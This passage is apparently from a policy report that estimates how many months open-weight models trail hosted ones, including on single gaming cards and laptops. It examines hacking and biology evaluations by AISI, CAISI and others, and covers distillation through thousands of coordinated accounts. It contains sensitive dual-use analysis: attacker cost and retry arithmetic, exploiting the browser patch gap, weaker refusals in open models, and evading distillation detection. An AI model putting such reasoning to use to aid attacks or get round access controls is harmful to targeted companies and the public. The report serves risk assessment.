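| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole code project) | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
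| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |

The lag was longer than six months on both sets of exam questions and on two of the agentic tests, and probably shorter on the other two. The biggest shortfall is on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends on obscure knowledge, and the biggest lead is in operating a computer.

There is reason to doubt some of these results. Qwen built CoWorkBench, so outsiders can't check whether the company tuned the model to it. Qwen also reports 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, against 53.4% for Opus 4.6, but the scores come from different versions of the test. Qwen corrected faulty tasks and ran its own models and Meta's on the corrected set, while for Opus it used the score Anthropic reported.

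The comparison with Qwen3.6-27B suggests that Alibaba's effort went mainly into coding. Between the two versions, the score on a long coding test called DeepSWE rose from 13.3% to 42.2%, while the score on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.4 points. Models had little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond by then. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index in September because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to tests with private questions.

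*How far behind are open models* found that the lag for open models of all sizes was about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. Nobody has published the same comparison for one-GPU models alone. If the difference is about the same for them, their lag of five and a half to nine months becomes nine to thirteen. Epoch AI's warning suggests the difference may be larger for small models. The current version of the Intelligence Index has harder and more private tests, and Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on it. Converting that score into a lag would require scores on the same version for the hosted models of late 2025 and early 2026.

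### What a matching score leaves out

Qwen3.8 27B run at home will differ from GPT-5.4 in several ways, some of which matter a lot, even though the two models match on an index.

Artificial Analysis tested the model on cloud companies' servers. The 16-bit version takes up 54 GB, so home users run a copy quantised to about 4 bits, and the published scores don't reflect the resulting loss of quality. Epoch AI's study has the same weakness, because it used 4-bit sizes to decide which models fit on one card but took their scores from general rankings and developers' reports.

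The score also depends on letting the model reason for a long time. Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B benchmarks* lists scores on the August index of 52 at the highest reasoning effort, 44 at medium effort and 35 with reasoning off. So a user who turns reasoning off to get quick answers is using a model that scores slightly below the older Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 38 with reasoning on.

Qwen3.8 27B is slow to finish tasks even on good hardware. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports an average of 28.8 minutes per task on the current index, nearly twice the median for comparable models. The model wrote 128 million tokens during the tests. At the measured 64 tokens a second, a single copy working on one task at a time would need 23 days to write that much. A company hosting a model can spread the work across many machines, which the owner of one card can't do.

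A mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3.5 35B-A3B runs much faster on a home graphics card than Qwen3.8 27B, because it uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.8 27B uses all of its parameters and the card has to read them every time. But Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 37 in April, when the slower Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, so choosing the faster model means accepting a longer lag.

Context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is less of a problem than it used to be. Qwen3.8 27B can handle 262,144 tokens, and Qwen ran several of its coding tests with a window of about that size. Epoch AI's 2025 limits assumed only 8,000 tokens. Under Epoch's other assumptions, the stored intermediate results for 262,144 tokens would take up about 227 GB, far more memory than any gaming card has.

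The newer design mostly solves this. Of the model's 64 layers, 48 keep a summary of fixed size however long the text gets. Only the other 16 store something for every token, and each of those stores 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers. The memory needed for the full window, at one byte per number, is:

16 × 2,048 × 262,144 bytes ≈ 8.6 GB

The 4-bit weights take up about 14.6 GB and the software about 2 GB of the roughly 25 GB needed, which fits on an RTX 5090 with room to spare. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives Meta's model a window of 131,000 tokens, about half as long as this model's, and calls that a little short for agents. Even when a long text fits in the window, a model may fail to find what it needs in it.

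Reliability is harder to judge from benchmark scores. If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the task about 90% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 37% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the true difference is smaller, but a small gap on short questions can still become a large one on tasks that take hours.

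Qwen3.8 27B leaves many long jobs unfinished. On the Agents' Last Exam test, it passed 20.4% of tasks on its first attempt, but its average score was 42.9, which suggests it often completes part of a task before failing. Its predecessor passed 10.6%, so the pass rate is improving fast.

Breadth of knowledge may improve much more slowly, because facts take up space in the parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B has nearly 15 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5 27B, from the same family, and scored −30 on AA-Omniscience, 12 points better than the smaller model. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models can't close this gap by reasoning harder. A model can work out a sum by reasoning, but it can't recall a fact it never stored. Users can connect it to web search, which helps with facts that are easy to look up.

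How long a local model takes to catch up depends on the job. Someone who wants a working program and can run the model overnight may not have to wait much longer than the benchmark lag. The wait may exceed a year for someone who needs obscure expertise or an agent that rarely fails.

### A forecast for laptops

Pateder forecasts a much longer lag in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*. Pateder expects a model at the level of Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, to run by 2029 on an ordinary MacBook Air, which costs about $1,000 and has about 16 GB of memory. That is a lag of about two and a half years. Epoch AI found a lag of under a year for gaming cards, which would put a model at Fable 5's level on one by the middle of 2027.

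The biggest reason for the difference is memory. By Epoch AI's arithmetic, a 16 GB machine holds a model of about 14 billion parameters, before accounting for the memory the operating system uses. An RTX 5090 holds a model of 40 billion. Pateder also assumes that laptops don't improve, and says this alone makes the estimate conservative, whereas Epoch AI's lag includes the move from a 24 GB card to a 32 GB one.

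*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives some evidence of how fast models improve when the hardware stays the same. It followed the best open model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The Intelligence Index score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, or 18.5 points a year. The article's description of this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months is misleading, because the index combines test scores that have a ceiling, and a model with 47 points isn't 4.7 times as intelligent as one with 10. A straight line is a safer way to extend the trend, though it may still be too optimistic, because the last points on a test are often the hardest to get.

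Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on the version of the index that it was using in June. Here is when a model at that level would arrive if scores on smaller machines also rose by 18.5 points a year:

| Memory | Starting point in April 2026 | Points to gain | Date at 18.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB card | Qwen3.5 27B, 42 | 23 | July 2027 |
| 16 GB laptop | gpt-oss-20B, about 24 | 41 | Mid-2028 |

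OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B barely fits on the laptop, since its weights alone take up about 12 GB at 4 bits. A better model of that size may also have existed by April, which would make the second date earlier.

Both dates are fairly close to the forecasts. The card reaches that capability 13 months after Fable 5's release, a little later than Epoch AI's range implies. The laptop reaches it about half a year before Pateder's deadline. So most of the apparent disagreement between the two forecasts disappears once they use the same hardware.

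Models that fit one graphics card may already be improving faster than estimated. Qwen3.8 27B scored 14 points higher on the same version of the index than Qwen3.6-27B, released within months of it. In August, Qwen3.8 27B was about 8 points behind Fable 5. At 18.5 points a year, that gap is five months' progress, which would mean a match in early 2027. However, one generation is weak evidence of a faster trend, and it is unclear how much of the jump came from tuning to the tests.

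Pateder's date is also for benchmarks only, and parity in real use would come 6 to 12 months later, in late 2029 for the laptop. Adding the same delay to the dates for the card gives mid-2027 to mid-2028, one to two years after Fable 5's release. The delay is a guess, but it is consistent with private tests of larger open models.

Factual knowledge is the most likely reason both forecasts could be wrong. Fable 5 scored 40 on the AA-Omniscience test, 82 points above Qwen3.5 27B. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) reports that this test has a 15% weight in the November 2026 version of the index, so a small model could make up the lost points by getting better at coding and office work. The first laptop model to match Fable 5's total may therefore still be far behind on factual knowledge. If the test made up most of the index, a laptop model might never match that total.

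## How long dangerous capabilities take to reach open models

The lag of about six months for open models of any size is an average over mathematics, science, coding and office work. Breaking into a company's network requires a much narrower set of skills, which may reach open models sooner or later than the average. The timing depends partly on what developers train for and on whether the skill requires something open models are bad at, such as following a plan for hours.

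A single skill can also jump within one generation. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says all the improvement came from further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

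The lag for a particular harm has to be estimated from tests of that harm. Several organisations have now run such tests for hacking, but there are very few for biology.

### AISI's study of hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first public comparison of how well open and hosted models can hack. It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at each task.

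AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. According to Import AI (2026), GLM-5.2 was released 4.3 months after Opus 4.6. AISI matched V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4-Pro. Import AI reads V4-Pro's score as between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 came out eight and a half months before V4-Pro.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

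The lag was longer on the network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best hosted models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro was at least seven months behind on the network.

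AISI compares its figure with the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk, but it's hard to say by how much because the older range comes from internal tests and the newer one from two models.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI didn't run the open models through their developers' own services, so the real costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help a lot if the model sometimes succeeds, but hardly at all if it always gets stuck in the same place.

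AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a determined attacker would.

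### Other estimates for hacking

CAISI independently found the same match in its July assessment. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, while its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about two months older than Opus 4.6. On CAISI's tests, hacking ability therefore reached open models somewhat sooner than general ability.

That difference may partly reflect which tests were public. Both of the main hacking tests CAISI used are public, while its general score includes PortBench, the private test on which GLM-5.2 did badly. Developers can train for public tests, but Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so it had less reason than usual to do so.

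Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, as METR does for software. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that ten professional security experts took part in the study. According to *Import AI 452*, the researchers built a set of 291 tasks and used the experts to calibrate how long each would take a person. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. GLM-5, an earlier open model from Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind the best hosted models.

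Lyptus also found that the task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It's a coincidence that the two figures are the same, but it makes the lag easy to interpret:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(5.7 ÷ 5.7) = 2

On this trend, the best hosted models could handle tasks about twice as long as GLM-5 could. The same lag in months would mean a bigger difference in ability if hosted models were improving faster. AISI estimates a shorter doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months for the period before Claude Mythos Preview. At that rate, the best hosted models could handle tasks 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as GLM-5 could.

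How much an attacker spends on tokens can matter more than the lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Lyptus originally gave each model two million tokens. When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with ten million, the length of task the model could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That gain equals ten months of progress at the rate the study found. If open models gained as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up the whole lag by spending more. Open models probably don't always gain that much, since GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's network even with 100 million tokens.

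The best estimate of GLM-5.3's lag comes from a version of Epoch AI's index made up of hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162. Barry puts the lag at 6 to 7 months, but this looks like the lag as of October, when Epoch AI reported it, rather than at GLM-5.3's release. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 by September 17, so the lag at release was about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview, which scored 165 on Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

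| Test | Open model | Hosted comparison | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
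| Lyptus, task length | GLM-5 | Best hosted models | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | About 5 months |

Four to seven months is a fair range for how far the best open model trails hosted models on the day it comes out. This range measures the gap between releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes that gap from the time an attacker takes to find an adequate substitute and from the time until anyone carries out an attack. It lists the time sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute among six quantities that remain unmeasured.

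### Whole attacks

Open models have been much worse at finishing an attack than at its individual steps. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security firm Irregular ran the open model GLM-5.2 on the firm's own test suites and placed it in a similar range to the hosted models GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though less reliable. GLM-5.2 did well on self-contained technical tasks but solved none of the scenarios that require several stages in a row, often getting through the early stages and then failing to build on them. All three hosted models did better on those scenarios.

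That weakness is already fading. Kimi K3, from July, reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, so an open model took three to four months to do it once. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

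Completing a task once is a low bar, however. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two best hosted models completed the network in six and seven of their ten attempts. The gap was even wider on ExploitBench, which scores models on how powerful an exploit they can build from each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they like, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best hosted models achieved it on 20.

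In the same month, the same open model was about three and a half months behind hosted models on one achievement and nowhere near matching them on another.

### Models that fit one graphics card

All the open models in these studies are far too large for one graphics card. GLM-5.2 would need 12 gaming cards even at 4 bits per parameter. There is little evidence on smaller models, and any estimate of how long hacking capabilities take to reach models that fit on one card is mostly inferred from general tests.

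Qwen3.8 27B, the best one-GPU model of August 2026, scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If it were also as good as GLM-5.2 at hacking, it would match Opus 4.6, which was 6.3 months old by then, but it probably isn't. It trailed Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line test that is closer to what a hacking agent does than any other test Qwen published scores for. It was also 15 points behind GLM-5.3 on the same test, according to Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3.

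Complete attacks are likely to be harder for small models than command-line tests suggest. GLM-5.2 is about 28 times the size of Qwen3.8 27B, but it couldn't finish any of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter, after checking on two general benchmarks that this didn't significantly harm its performance. Someone with one graphics card has to compress a model to about 4 bits per parameter, and a small loss of accuracy at each step adds up over a 32-step attack.

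The time each attempt takes is also a problem. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its network. Much of that is probably text that the model rereads, which is quick. But if the model wrote a tenth of it, one attempt would take 43 hours at 64 tokens a second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Qwen3.8 27B on cloud servers.

Open models that run on one GPU therefore probably lag hosted models by a little over six months on short hacking tasks, and could easily lag by more than a year on whole attacks. Confidence in both estimates is low. Testing Qwen3.8 27B directly on AISI's 70 tasks would give better evidence than this indirect reasoning.

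A small model may be useful to an expert sooner than that. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that researchers are getting better at finding software flaws with open models that are weaker than the best hosted ones. The researchers can do the parts that the model can't.

### Biology

The main worry about biology is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The clearest comparison between an open and a hosted model is more than a year old. OpenAI made it before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's best hosted model, on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory.

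OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, less than four months before gpt-oss-120b. Two other open models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, and one of them, DeepSeek's R1 update of late May, came out only six weeks after o3. That lag is implausibly short, given how far open models trailed on nearly everything else. It may reflect the test more than the real gap, because the best models, open and hosted, all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and scores that close together can't measure a lag very well.

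At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 GB, which is too much for one gaming card but doesn't require a rack of servers. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities to those already available from open models.

Assessments from 2026 are less precise. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of its sensitive biology questions than US models did, and in more detail. But CAISI scored only compliance and detail, not accuracy, so this is evidence about refusals rather than ability.

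The time open models took to catch up at hacking isn't a reliable guide to how long they will take in biology, and AISI explicitly warns against this kind of inference from its hacking results. Chinese developers train hard for coding, which carries over to hacking, but there's no equally good reason to think that they train hard for laboratory work. In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, as Zhang notes. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking in June, so if biology followed the same schedule, a downloadable model reached the level that worried Anthropic after about four months.

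The link between a model's score and the danger it poses is also much less clear here than in hacking. AISI reports that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting. An AI agent can carry out a hacking step by itself, but a person following a protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If attackers mainly lack advice, open models may already provide enough of it or soon will. But if the laboratory work is the main obstacle, a lag measured on written questions is weak evidence of when the danger will arrive.

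### When an open model is good enough

Each kind of harm requires some level of ability, and an attacker doesn't need the best model in the world to reach it. If T is the level required, the delay that access controls can provide for that harm is:

delay = (date an open model reaches T) − (date a hosted model reached T)

The delay ends when an open model reaches T. The general lag between hosted and open models may later grow from six months to a year, but a longer lag does not restore control over a harm that people can already cause with a downloaded model.

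Open models can already carry out one kind of attack on browsers. Browser developers often publish the code for a security fix before they ship it to users, and in the meantime the code can reveal the flaw. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Keeping criminals away from hosted models therefore no longer prevents this attack, though a better hosted model might make it cheaper.

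A case from earlier in 2026 probably belongs in the same category. Lawfare cites an OALABS Research report on a single hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. By June, the open model GLM-5.2 roughly matched both models on most tests. In Lawfare's view, attackers can't simply ask an open model to run a whole campaign. But this hacker used AI as a tool, and someone similar could now do so with open models that nobody can switch off.

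Much ordinary crime requires even less. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most challenges in hacking tests, because criminals want easy money. They still make plenty from flaws that have been public for years, and Sanabria sees little sign that they are using AI to discover new ones. If that's right, open models have been capable enough for such crimes for some time, and controls on this year's best hosted models do little to prevent them.

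"Good enough" is rarely a sharp line, though. Kimi K3 completed AISI's network once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker whose model succeeds once in ten attempts (p = 0.1) needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. With a hosted model that succeeds seven times in ten, two attempts are enough. At under $100 each, 22 attempts are a minor expense for someone who can retry unnoticed, but 21 failures would give a company that monitors its network a lot of warning. The weaker model may therefore be useless against a monitored network even if it is good enough against an unmonitored one. Even after an open model reaches T, a better hosted model could still increase the number of attacks or the number of people able to carry them out.

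Someone with an ordinary account may also find a weaker open model more useful than the best hosted one, because the open model refuses less. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on that model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused more often when a request stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. CAISI had to measure hosted models' abilities on versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. Where refusals make the weaker open model more useful, the lag between the two models' abilities overstates the delay.

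The level of capability an attack requires can also rise. Lee's exploits depend on the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. If browser developers shortened that time enough, GLM-5.3 would be too slow to take advantage of it. An attacker would then need a better model, and access controls on the best hosted models would matter again for that attack.

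## What shortens or lengthens the lag

Most companies that publish weights have far less computing power than the companies they follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Despite this gap, open models are only months behind. How long the lag stays this short depends partly on technical trends and partly on what a few companies decide to publish.

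### Why old capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain with a simple model how the same progress spreads old capabilities and produces new ones. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware converts the money into computing operations (f_h), and algorithms convert the operations into performance p (f_a):

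p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both conversions improve every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance therefore falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Suppose training becomes six times cheaper in a year. A model that used to cost $600 million now costs $100 million, and a smaller company can afford to build it. But the company that originally spent $600 million can spend that much again and get a model that would have cost $3.6 billion a year earlier. The smaller company can match last year's best model but is still behind the larger company.

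So leaders can stay ahead indefinitely even as every capability they reach spreads to everyone else. Someone who needs a particular level of ability to do harm can get it once it spreads, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

Leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithms secret, which lengthens the lag. The lag shortens when performance nears a ceiling. For example, once a model reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, more compute barely improves it, and cheaper models catch up.

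The basic model also assumes that developers can only use what they train themselves. That assumption fails once a developer publishes weights, because anyone can then use what a large investor paid to train. The any-size lag therefore depends mostly on the best-funded developers willing to publish, and hardly at all on what an individual could afford to train.

### How fast training gets cheaper

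*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. The estimate comes from comparing models' scores on the paper's common scale with the compute used to train them, then separating the improvement due to software from that due to extra compute. Models tuned to the benchmarks can inflate this estimate.

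A rough calculation turns this rate into a lag. Suppose a leader trains with R times as much compute as a follower, both increase their compute by a factor of g each year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e each year. Then:

lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln(e × g)

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, so g is about 4. With a tenfold compute gap and e = 6, the lag is 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 24, or 8.7 months. That fits open models' lag on private tests but is longer than their lag on public ones. The calculation is crude, partly because Epoch AI's tenfold gap is in total spending on compute, and the gap between individual training runs may be smaller.

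Followers can probably cut the compute needed for a capability by more than sixfold a year, because they know the capability is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. A direct measure compares the compute used by the first model to reach a given score with the compute later models needed to reach it. For models released from 2023 to 2025, this gives typical reductions of 10- to 60-fold a year. Putting those rates into the formula gives a lag of 5 to 7.5 months.

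These rates are unreliable, however, ranging from about twofold a year to many thousandfold depending on the score chosen. The first model to reach a score sometimes uses far more compute than necessary, which makes the next one look very efficient. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI's Grok 3, and it reached a similar score with far less estimated compute, but software did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Newer models also tend to reason for longer before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Even so, tenfold is probably more accurate for followers than sixfold.

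Developers can catch up quickly once someone else has proved an idea, as DeepSeek did with R1. OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length worked, and several other developers reproduced the result within months. Epoch AI speculates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1. If software improved only sixfold a year, a tenfold saving in compute would take 15 months, but DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after the first hosted model with the same score.

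Even a follower that fully understood a new hosted model on the day of its release would still need time to train its own. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long that takes, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

### Distillation

A developer can distil a hosted model by sending it many questions and tasks and training another model on the answers. This doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 4 billion would cost $100,000 and 100 billion would cost $2.5 million.

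DeepSeek's own experiments show how well the method works on small models. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs:

| Model | Parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

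The 32-billion-parameter model fits on one gaming card and kept nearly all of R1's ability on the mathematics problems. It lost more on the science questions, where the smallest model scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. So distillation can shorten the one-GPU lag a lot for some skills and much less for others.

It's harder to say how much distillation helps across the board. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times. If it shrank a tenfold compute gap to an effective threefold one, the formula with e = 6 would give a lag of 4.1 months instead of 8.7. (The higher catch-up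 rates already include help from distillation, so combining them with this adjustment would count it twice.)

On these rough figures, a company that could stop distillation of its hosted model would add four or five months to the lag. Access controls would then both keep misusers waiting for an open model and make that model arrive later.

Distillation is hard to stop. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, using about 24,000 accounts according to Forkast. Spread over that many accounts, 4 billion tokens in 18 days would be about 9,300 tokens per account per day, which is unremarkable for a single user. A developer therefore has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

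Claude Fable 5 had also been on sale for about eighteen days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, because the US government's order had taken it off the market for most of June. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable on a large scale. If Moonshot used only the public service, it could have collected enough answers to improve K3 late in training, but most of the model's ability must have come from elsewhere.

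Lambert thinks distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is becoming less important (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*, 2026). Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. Another model's answers can't fully replace that experience. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects (2026), predicts that new restrictions on distillation won't decide how far open models trail. Epoch AI agrees that developers who are catching up need to do their own reinforcement learning, but considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how they keep up.

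Hacking offers some evidence for Lambert's view. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much worse than American models at building exploits. That's plausible, since hosted models refuse many requests for exploits, which leaves few examples to distill. But while K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own exploitation test, an unreleased version of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% about three months later. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot reported using much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot may also have used distilled data, but refusals by hosted models didn't delay the skill for long.

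Controls on distillation also stop working once a strong open model exists. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Anyone can do the same on their own servers, where no one can monitor them or close their account. Hosted companies can therefore delay a large open model, but they can do little to slow others from distilling it into one that fits on a gaming card.

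### Memory and long reasoning

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Memory, the tighter limit for someone running a model at home, has improved much more slowly. Nvidia launched the 24 GB RTX 3090 in 2020 at $1,499 and the 32 GB RTX 5090 in 2025 at $1,999. Both cards cost about $62 per gigabyte at launch, and the best gaming card gained only a third more memory in over four years.

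Most of the progress on one card therefore has to come from getting more ability out of each parameter. One way is to train small models on far more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use 20 times as much as the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend for getting the best model from a fixed training budget. A developer who exceeds the recommended ratio spends more on training to reach the same performance, but gets a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

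The largest open models are getting harder to run at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K3, whose weights would fill the memory of 44 gaming cards, as the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. A model like this shortens the lag for open models of any size, but it only helps someone with one card if a developer distils it into a much smaller model.

Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* contrasts building a bigger model with letting a model reason for longer. Longer reasoning helps home users because a small model can partly make up for its size by taking more time. But data centres have a large advantage on tasks that need a great deal of reasoning.

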